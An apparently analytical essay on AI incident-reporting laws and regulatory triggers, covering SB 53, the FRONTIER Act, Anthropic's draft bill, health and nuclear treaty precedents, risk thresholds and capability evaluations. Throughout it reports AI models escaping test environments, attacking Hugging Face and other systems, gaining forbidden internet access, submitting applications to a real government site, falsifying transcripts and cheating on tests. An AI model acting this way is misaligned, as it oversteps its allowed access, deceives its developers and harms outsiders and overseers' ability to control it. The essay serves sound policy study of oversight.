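Governor Newsom responded on September 18 by signing the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave a state agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency was to consider broadening the definition of critical safety incidents to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported.

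LawAI proposed detailed amendments to SB 53 in response. Four kinds of event would become reportable whether or not any harm resulted:

- someone gains unauthorized access to unreleased model weights, alters them or copies them out
- a model circumvents its developer's controls
- a model carries out an autonomous cyberattack
- critical infrastructure suffers damage or disruption

The amendments would also lower the threshold for actual harm. Any death, serious injury or substantial property damage would count if a model materially contributed to it through automated AI research or in one of SB 53's catastrophic-risk categories, such as help with biological weapons. One death would be enough where SB 53 now requires more than 50 casualties.

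LawAI prefers events that people can observe because a developer can't confidently judge whether a model's deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Two honest companies could read the same falsified transcript and disagree about whether it does. A company, or an investigator a year later, can more easily establish whether a model broke into somebody else's computer.

Several other amendments would keep the list from going out of date. The Office of Emergency Services could add new kinds of incident by regulation. Frontier developers would have to report incidents involving any of their foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The Hugging Face breach shows why the broader coverage matters, because the public record doesn't establish whether the model chiefly responsible exceeded that figure. If it didn't, SB 53 wouldn't have required a report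 even if the model had killed someone. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap, since its list also covers only frontier models.

Finally, LawAI would require developers to report near misses and any other incident that they consider important for public safety, public health or national security. This reintroduces judgment, though LawAI argues that it creates little legal uncertainty because a developer knows what it believes. But a complacent developer would have nothing to report, and officials would struggle to prove that a developer had secretly been worried, so the clause is useful mostly for companies that already want to cooperate.

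Observable events can also be trivial. OpenAI notes that most cheating by its models consists of simple shortcuts, such as finding answers on public websites. Suppose a developer runs 10 million agent sessions a month and a model gets around some restriction in 1 in 100,000 of them. If each of these counted as circumventing the developer's controls, the state would receive 100 reports a month from that company alone, most of them about nothing dangerous. Officials would need a severity threshold, which would require some of the judgment LawAI wants to avoid.

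Experience with cybersecurity suggests that defining which incidents count could take years. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and four years later still had not settled which incidents it covered.

The state agency's recommendations, which came out on November 18, include expanded incident reporting. The Governor of California justified them partly by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. SB 53's definition will stay the same unless the Legislature amends it.

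Federal reporting is also unsettled. In October, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, then put an official in charge of designing a process for doing so (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The practices that federal agencies published that month were voluntary. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies were still deciding for themselves at the end of November how, when and what to report.

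### How health and nuclear treaties handle the same problem

Two treaties already require governments to report certain events before anyone can count the casualties. One is the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations. By the 1980s, the regulations required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in late 2002, they didn't require China to report it.

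The revised regulations of 2005 replaced the short list with a decision procedure. Countries must still report four diseases in every case: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. For other events, national health officials ask four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
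- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If they answer yes to any two, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. A cluster of unexplained pneumonia would probably qualify as both serious and unusual, even if nobody had yet identified the virus. The regulations count "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease" as an event, so a country might have to report something that hasn't made anyone ill.

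This procedure requires judgment, but less than SB 53's deception clause does. Officials answer four questions that are each narrower than whether a pandemic has become materially more likely, and they can be unsure about two of them and still know that they must report. The combination of a short fixed list and a procedure for surprises resembles LawAI's plan, which pairs specified events with a broader clause for near misses. Similar questions for AI might be whether a model acted outside its instructions, whether it affected anyone outside the company, whether the behavior was new, and whether other developers' models might do the same. For the Hugging Face breach, the answer to at least the first three would have been yes.

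A country can still be slow to report, so the regulations let the WHO use information from other sources and ask the country to verify it. On December 31, 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked China for information the next day and received a reply on January 3. An AI regulator that relied only on developers' reports could not learn of an incident this way. The FRONTIER Act would at least let members of the public report incidents.

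The other precedent followed the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on April 26, 1986. The Soviet Union didn't announce the accident until April 28, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it took effect a month later. It requires a country to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and any states that may be affected when an accident at one of the country's facilities releases or is likely to release radioactive material. The duty applies only if the release has crossed or may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state.

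The convention can require a country to notify others before anyone is hurt, and even before a release has happened. But it sets no numerical threshold for radiological safety significance, and it doesn't require countries to report near misses. A reactor core could melt inside an intact containment building without triggering the duty to notify, if no significant release across a border was likely. Other operators could learn a lot from an accident like that, just as other AI developers could learn from a model that nearly escaped. The convention's purpose is to warn neighbors of a danger already on its way. Governments agreed on it quickly, perhaps because it requires them only to share information.

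### When nobody notices, or there is no warning

Any country with the right instruments can detect radioactive fallout, but an AI incident may leave no trace outside the company. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered an attack, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own models only on July 20. If the models had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, no outsider could have raised the alarm. In another case that Hoefer describes, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website between May and August. Anthropic disclosed this in October.

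The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline runs from the time a developer learns the relevant facts, which gives companies a reason not to look too closely for incidents. Suppose a developer has ten reportable incidents a year, and each report costs it $5 million in investigations, legal fees and lost business. Improving its monitoring to catch eight of the ten instead of two would raise its annual reporting costs from $10 million to $40 million and make the company look worse, even though it was better run.

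Companies have their own reasons to look for incidents. A model that cheats on a test gives its developer false results, and the agents in July attacked OpenAI's own systems too. The bill would also require large developers to have a method for identifying incidents. LawAI's proposal would go further by imposing a general duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures, so that a company couldn't use ignorance as an excuse. It would also require developers to keep evidence of an incident for five years and let the state compel records and testimony.

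These powers matter because voluntary investigations can leave out the most important questions. According to Mission Local, the outside investigators OpenAI invited agreed not to examine whether the company had acted appropriately on what it knew and when. A regulator enforcing a 72-hour deadline would have to answer that question. It would also have to decide whether a company "learns" something when one team sees it in May, even if the managers in charge don't understand it until July.

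GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, including those that occur during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposes trials of a safe harbor, which would spare companies some penalties if they report early and candidly. Aviation has similar arrangements. A safe harbor gives companies less reason to stay silent, but it could also protect a company whose carelessness caused the incident. The protection could reasonably cover the report while leaving the company liable for damage to outsiders.

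Even perfect reporting helps only if a catastrophe gives some warning. Let w be the chance that a reportable incident comes first, d the chance that someone detects and reports it, and r the chance that the response then prevents the catastrophe. The share of catastrophes that the trigger prevents is

w · d · r

If these chances are 60%, 50% and 50%, the trigger prevents 15% of catastrophes. Raising detection to 90% would increase this to 27%. No improvement in detection or response could raise it above 60%, because the other 40% of catastrophes are not preceded by a reportable incident. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has a good estimate of w for AI.

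The chance of a warning probably varies with the type of catastrophe. A model that eventually escapes its developer's control for good may well have tried and failed before, as the events of 2026 suggest. Misuse by an ordinary customer may give less warning. If the group in the pathogen example had paid for access to the model instead of stealing it, there might have been no theft, loss of control or deception of the developer. Newsom's order refers to several apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons. Unless somebody was hurt, such an attempt wouldn't fit any of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, although LawAI's clause on near misses could cover it.

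An incident is therefore a good trigger for duties that make sense only after something has gone wrong, such as reporting, preserving evidence and investigating, but a poor one for the first round of testing or security. A developer that had to protect its weights only after someone had stolen them would start too late, even if the thieves hadn't yet hurt anyone.

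## What is lost in moving from harm to the risk of harm?

Some catastrophes, such as an attack by an ordinary paying customer, may come without any reportable incident beforehand. A law triggered by the risk of catastrophe can still take effect in time, because the risk exists before anything has gone wrong. But someone has to estimate that risk. Officials can count deaths and can usually establish whether a theft happened, but nobody can observe a probability, and two competent people with the same evidence may disagree about it by a factor of ten. The law's effect therefore depends on who makes the estimate, how sure they have to be, and how near the danger has to be.

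### Probability and severity

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes industries that already limit the probability of a harm of a given severity. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For a British nuclear plant, an annual risk of killing a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000.

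The worse an accident would be, the lower the limit on its probability has to be. Suppose a regulator tolerates an average of 0.05 deaths a year from some activity. An accident that kills 50 people could then have a yearly probability of up to 1 in 1,000, because 50 × 0.001 = 0.05. For an accident that kills 50 million people, the limit would be 1 in a billion. A regulator that thinks society recovers more easily from many small accidents than from one huge one would set the second limit even lower.

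SB 53 specifies a severity but no probability, so it contains only half of a risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues give an example of a full threshold, in which a model may add at most a stated number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. A company that commits to such a figure in advance has a harder time persuading itself, just before a launch, that the risk is acceptable. The figure also doesn't commit the company to particular safety measures that may turn out to be wrong.

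Koessler and colleagues nevertheless advised against basing decisions on risk thresholds alone, because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable. They also warned that a threshold gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. They recommended using risk thresholds mainly to work out which model capabilities should lead to extra precautions, and relying on them more directly if the estimates improved.

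### Why estimates of AI risk differ so much

Aviation engineers can't confirm a failure rate like one in a billion per hour by flying, since they would need about 3 billion flight-hours without a failure to be 95% confident of it. Instead, they calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If a plane has three independent control systems, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion.

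The same calculation is much less reliable for AI. Suppose a model has three safeguards against helping with biological weapons, and each misses 1 in 100 dangerous requests. If the safeguards fail independently, 1 dangerous request in a million gets through. If any trick that beats one of them beats them all, 1 in 100 gets through. The same test results are therefore consistent with two rates that differ by a factor of 10,000. Unlike metal fatigue, an attacker also looks for tricks that work, which pushes the true rate toward 1 in 100.

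Developers can ask experts for their judgment instead. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. But experts can disagree a lot, which a median doesn't show. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, while between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least 10%. These estimates are for the whole technology, but a regulator needs one for a particular model over the next few months, which is probably harder to make.

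A tenfold disagreement about risk can reverse a decision. Suppose the law forbids the release of any model with more than a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If one evaluator estimates the chance at 1 in 3,000 and another at 1 in 300, the company may release the model under the first estimate but not under the second.

The regulator would have to wait a long time to learn from experience which evaluator was right. If ten such models were in use for five years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be about 98% on the first estimate and 85% on the second, so the regulator would learn very little from five years without one.

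British nuclear regulation is less affected by disagreement over risk estimates because it has two limits, a hundredfold apart. Between them, operators have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A tenfold disagreement can move a plant into or out of this middle band, but it can't move a plant from broadly acceptable to unacceptable. AI legislation could copy this by requiring more safeguards between the limits and banning only what exceeds the upper limit.

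### "Foreseeable" and "material"

American legislators have mostly described the level of risk with adjectives, while aviation and nuclear regulators use numbers. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, both cover a "foreseeable and material risk".

A risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer could have anticipated it. Foreseeability has little to do with likelihood. A house fire in any given year, for instance, is foreseeable but improbable. Requiring foreseeability protects companies from blame for surprises, but more risks become foreseeable as researchers learn more. After the Hugging Face breach, no developer could plausibly call a model's escape from a test environment unforeseeable.

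The AI laws don't specify a probability, so how likely a harm must be depends on the word "material". In ordinary legal use, a material fact is one important enough to affect a decision. The Supreme Court ruled in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case, that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If courts read the AI laws in the same way, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic could be material while the same chance of an accident that injures 51 people might not be. That would be a sensible result, but developers can't be sure of it until a court rules.

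Vague wording matters far less in a disclosure law, where a disagreement usually leads to a longer report, than in a law where it determines whether the government can shut down a product that millions of people use.

### The same casualty figures in two bills

Two federal proposals from 2026, the FRONTIER Act and a draft that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress, would give the government this power. Both use the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion. Politico published the Anthropic draft on October 16. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the draft represents proposals it had been advocating since June. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) notes that a judge in Washington, D.C., would make the decision.

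| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the danger | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control | A biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control |
| Nearness of the danger | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk |
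| Who decides first | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, after Commerce petitions it |
| How far the court defers to Commerce | It can overturn a final order only if the order is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful | Not at all |
| Harm that the order itself would do | Not mentioned in the required finding | The court must consider harm to the developer, users and the public |

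Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary normally has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too imminent to wait. The Secretary then issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing within the department, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. The Secretary has to show "adequate evidence" for the order.

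A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary has to issue a final order with written reasons. The final order lasts 90 days and is renewable if the Secretary makes a new finding based on current facts. The penalty for violations is up to $10 million a day.

The Secretary can tailor an order, for instance by cutting off certain users or allowing the model to run only with specified safeguards. This makes uncertain estimates less of a problem, because mistakenly disabling one feature does much less damage than mistakenly withdrawing the whole model.

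The bill also contains a test that weighs benefits against risks, but it isn't part of the emergency power. Licensed outside evaluators apply it when they assess the largest developers, which they must do at least every six months. They judge whether a developer has reduced its risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. If a model fails this test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the evaluator must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then act without considering benefits, and can also act without a referral.

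Suppose a model brings $2 billion a year in benefits and might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 500. An evaluator who estimates that chance at 1 in 1,000 calculates an expected loss of $1 billion a year and passes the model. One who estimates it at 1 in 100 calculates an expected loss of $10 billion a year and fails it.

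The more useful a model is, the more danger this test permits. If the benefits were $20 billion a year, the model would pass with a yearly chance of catastrophe just under 1 in 50. That may be the right answer for someone who receives the benefits, but a pandemic would also kill people who had never used the model. Koessler and colleagues count weighing harms against benefits among the value judgments any risk threshold requires, and they consider regulators the most legitimate people to do it. The FRONTIER Act leaves much of this judgment to private evaluators, under rules and licenses from the Commerce Department.

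It also protects those evaluators from lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe, unless their willful misconduct leads to death or serious injury. An evaluator that underestimates a risk could lose its license but wouldn't usually have to pay for the damage.

### Should a court decide first?

Critics attacked Anthropic's draft within days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft would make it very hard to block a dangerous model. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to either. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft tells the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it. He thinks the draft would probably make orders blocking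 a model harder to obtain than under existing law, partly because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk.

The evaluators are another weak point, because they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering developers the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Such competition would create the incentive for low estimates of risk that Koessler and colleagues warned about, and the developer would choose the evaluator and might pay it.

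Anthropic replied through Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers, but that the power to halt a model was substantial and "should be guarded against abuse". He accepted that the bar couldn't be so high that nobody ever used the power. He said the casualty and damage figures came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them.

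Mowshowitz answers that workplace and chemical accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a frontier AI mistake may be irreversible, so the government should block first and argue later. He adds that even the workplace safety law lets the Labor Secretary get a temporary restraining order from a judge without notifying the employer. A judge can sign such an order within hours, which isn't much slower than a Cabinet secretary, so Anthropic's analogy supports a faster procedure than its critics fear, if the bill includes one.

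The case for judicial restraint rests on the risk that a government will misuse the power, and Anthropic has reason to worry about this. The Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk, and on March 26, 2026, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in the dispute, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that the company was fighting the Pentagon in court when it published its framework. Even Hashim describes the executive branch as "capricious".

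An estimated risk is much easier to abuse than a body count. An official who wants to punish a company can't invent 51 deaths, but can easily choose the higher of two expert estimates. The FRONTIER Act is vulnerable to this abuse because no court can review a provisional order before a final order exists, except to hear a claim that the power itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer could lose up to 45 days of business and never get an ordinary court hearing. For a model that earns $50 million a day, that would be up to $2.25 billion. The threat of that loss alone might be enough to make a company cooperate on something unrelated.

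Both sides have valid concerns, and a bill could address them by letting Commerce suspend a model immediately and letting the developer challenge the suspension in court the next day. The suspension would stay in force until the judge ruled. Mowshowitz favors a formal power that companies could quickly challenge and complains that the government's earlier ad hoc action against Anthropic's Fable 5 damaged relations with allies.

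How sure the decision-maker has to be matters as much as who it is. Suppose the law allows a suspension if the yearly chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 1,000. An expert thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is badly flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. Otherwise, the risk is 1 in 100,000. The average is

0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.003

or about 1 in 333, three times the limit. But a judge who asks whether the risk is more likely than not to exceed the limit would say no, because there is a 70% chance that it is far below it. For irreversible harm, the average is the better guide, and a drafter who wants courts to use it should write that into the law. Otherwise judges may fall back on the usual civil standard, under which something has to be more likely than not.

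These disputes have slowed legislation. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to…*, citing Punchbowl's sources, reports that disagreements with Anthropic put a Senate agreement on hold and that the company objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing injunction power.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording in its draft that overrides state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Cimino promised only continued dialogue on the power to block models. Amodei (2026) followed in November with an early outline of possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which includes giving evaluators embedded in AI companies access like an employee's. These evaluators would probably see more than those who visit periodically, and so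 could estimate the risk better.

### Does "imminent" bring back the delay?

A trigger based on risk can be met years before any harm. The word "imminent" could undo this advantage if courts take it to mean that the deaths themselves must be close.

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights on June 1. On May 20, an evaluator finds that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Any group that tried would need about ten months, and nobody knows of one that is trying. If the government can act only when the attack itself is imminent, it can't act in May. By the following March the attack may be days away, but thousands of people have copies of the weights, and no order to the developer can recall them.

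American law offers a better reading of "imminent". In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated land, the Supreme Court explained that a danger can be imminent if the threat exists now, even if people feel its effects only later. The federal workplace safety law covers a danger that could kill or seriously injure someone immediately, or before officials could remove it through their ordinary procedures. The workplace test would make the risk in the example imminent in May, because ordinary enforcement would take longer than the 12 days left before the release.

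The FRONTIER Act's definition is close to the reading in *Meghrig*, because it requires the risk, but not the harm, to be "present or impending." Taken literally, any catastrophic risk that exists today is present, so "imminent" would add almost nothing. Courts are reluctant to treat a word as having no effect, and a developer's lawyers would use this to argue for a narrower meaning. Anthropic's draft also attaches "imminent" to the risk, but a court that owes Commerce no deference would be freer to choose the narrower meaning.

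The severity figure can cause delay too. 陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, a Chinese commentary on Anthropic's draft, observes that no publicly disclosed AI safety incident has reached the draft's threshold. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the draft covers damage that a model might do, and an incident can reveal a risk much larger than the harm it caused. But when OpenAI's agents first got forbidden internet access in May, officials would still have had to persuade a judge that more than $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties was both foreseeable and imminent, and they would very likely have failed. When no catastrophe has happened yet, the most convincing evidence of a risk that large is often a smaller disaster, so a demanding court might not be persuaded until one occurs.

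One definition of risk in international law has no such condition. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, adopted draft articles on preventing harm that crosses borders. They apply to lawful activities that risk causing significant harm in another country through their physical consequences. They define risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The articles therefore cover a dam that is very unlikely to burst but would drown a city across the border if it did.

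The articles don't need to require that harm be imminent because their main duties are much milder than a shutdown. A government has to assess the risk, require its prior authorization for the activity, take appropriate measures to prevent or minimize the harm, and notify and consult countries that may be affected. If it greatly overestimates the risk, these steps take some time and money. A law on frontier AI could similarly make imminence a condition for suspending a model but not for testing or securing it.

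Governments have not turned the articles into a treaty, and the articles would fit AI imperfectly. A pathogen made with a model's help has the physical consequences they require, but a cyberattack that only empties bank accounts may not. The articles also set no minimum for what counts as a low probability, and the country where the activity takes place makes the first assessment. If its neighbor thinks the danger is ten times greater, the two have to consult. If they still disagree, the first country can go ahead, as long as it takes the neighbor's interests into account.

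## What is lost in moving from risk to what a model can do?

Drafters replace the probability of a disaster with a capability mainly because testers can measure a capability on the model itself, before release, and somebody else can repeat the test. Two experts who disagree tenfold about the chance of a catastrophe may never learn which of them was right, but they can test whether a model can break into a web browser by giving it one to attack.

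A capability threshold also requires fewer estimates than a risk threshold. The yearly chance of a biological attack depends on how many people try, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how often safeguards interfere. Setting a capability threshold requires estimating only how much the model could help an attempt succeed.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was an early example. It covered models that showed, or that someone could easily modify to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", the economy or public health. Its three examples were "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the hacking of a wide range of targets, and evading human control through deception. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes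 that a model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block users from the dangerous abilities.

The order specified no test or passing score. It directed the Commerce Department to write technical conditions and, in the meantime, used a count of computing operations to determine which companies had to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished.

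A drafter can name a specific test and score or describe the ability in words, and AI companies have tried both. A company can easily check whether a model reaches the score, but the test may soon be out of date. A description lasts longer but gives lawyers more to argue about.

### The thresholds companies have set for themselves

SB 53 leaves capability thresholds to developers, so the thresholds in use come from company policies. The table paraphrases the main ones from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (revised July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

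| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A higher threshold covers novel weapons | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
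| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | High: as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates |

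Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

These definitions are less firm than they look. Google DeepMind's refer to expected harm, so applying them still requires part of the risk estimate that capability thresholds were supposed to avoid. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, points out that OpenAI's biological threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If 10,000 novices tried to make a weapon, one would succeed at the lower figure and all 10,000 at the higher.

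A threshold also depends on what a new model is compared with. Suppose each new model helps novices 20% more than the one before. No model looks alarming next to its predecessor, but after ten of them the help has grown about sixfold (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A statute that compared a model's danger only with that of models already on sale would miss the gradual increase.

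Anthropic reworded a capability threshold three times between April and July 2026. In July it decided that its threshold for AI research wouldn't be met if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it, so that overall progress stayed constant. Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A legislature would struggle to make corrections at that pace, though an agency might manage.

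Anthropic had already given up fixed tests in October 2024. It found that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Its policy now calls for a strong argument that a model is safe, though the company concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge these arguments for now, but Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately do so.

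A state may also be unable to enforce the best-known thresholds. California's SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its published framework, but OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for things like existential threats, far above SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties, and leaves the statutory definition to other documents.

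### From a feared attack to a test score

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, shows how much a developer assumes when it uses a capability threshold. The company feared an attack with a biological weapon that would cause catastrophic casualties. Its threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

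Anthropic described one of the tests in Opus 4's system card (a developer's published account of its testing). Volunteers had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic judged that it could no longer rule out the dangerous capability and released the model with stronger safeguards.

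| Step | Assumption |
| --- | --- |
| From the attack to the skill | Lack of know-how is what stops most would-be attackers, rather than lack of materials, money or desire |
| From the skill to the test | People who write a better plan are also better able to carry it out |
| From the test to the score | The volunteers resemble attackers, the graders can recognize a workable plan, and the testers got the model's best work |
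| From the score to the decision | The danger begins somewhere near this score, and the safeguards stop most people who would misuse the model |

*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats an earlier version of Anthropic's policy as a measurement model, which uses things people can observe, such as test scores, to infer something they can't, such as catastrophic risk. Such measurements need to be reliable, so that different testers get the same answer, and valid, so that the answer is about the right thing. Measuring capability instead of risk improves reliability but loses some validity. How much validity is lost depends heavily on the step from planning to doing, which researchers have now tested.

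### Better answers, but not much more success in the lab

On written tests, models have been ahead of most specialists for some time. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology labs. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22.1% of the questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

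Novices can also gain much of this ability by using models. In a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, novices worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted, although all of this work took place at a computer.

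In a laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues (2026) ran between June and August 2025, 153 people with little relevant experience attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned some to use AI models and the rest to use only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks, so the researchers found no sign that the models helped anyone get through the whole process.

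The models may have helped with the individual steps. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Pooling all five, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. If an attack took five such steps and the help was the same at each, a factor of 1.4 would multiply the chance of finishing by about 5.4 (1.4^5), while a factor of 1 would leave it unchanged. The trial's results are consistent with both factors, though a regulator would want to treat them very differently.

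The fourfold gain on computer tasks shrank to between no gain and a modest one in the laboratory. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (February 2026), produced by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, concludes more generally that performance on tests before release doesn't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

This isn't very reassuring about current models, because the lab trial used models from mid-2025 and its results came out in 2026, when much stronger ones were available. Anthropic (2026) describes the same problem with an extensive lab trial it supported. The results were ambiguous, and studies of this kind take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can't make a strong case that the biological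 risk is low, but those tests can't show that the risk is high either.

A law triggered by a quick written test would now probably cover every frontier model, but if the law required a laboratory trial instead, the results would usually arrive after the model had been in use for months.

### How hard the testers try

A model's score also depends on how much effort testers put into drawing out its abilities, which researchers call elicitation. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, measured this with a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network and a shorter attack on an industrial control system. It gave models different limits on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model. The researchers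 saw no sign of a plateau, so a criminal with more money than the testers might get more from the same model.

A model's score also depends on the software around it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports 99% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model copes with unfamiliar environments. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the test's organizers as reporting 63% without a new adapter connecting the model to the test, and 99% with it. If a law had set its threshold at 80% on this test, the choice of adapter would have decided whether the law applied to the model.

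Developers can accidentally miss some of a model's abilities. In 2024, a year after adopting its policy, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. It thought the tests were unlikely to have substantially understated the model's abilities. But repeated attempts can make a large difference. A model that finds a working attack in only 5% of attempts has about a 92% chance of finding at least one in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92).

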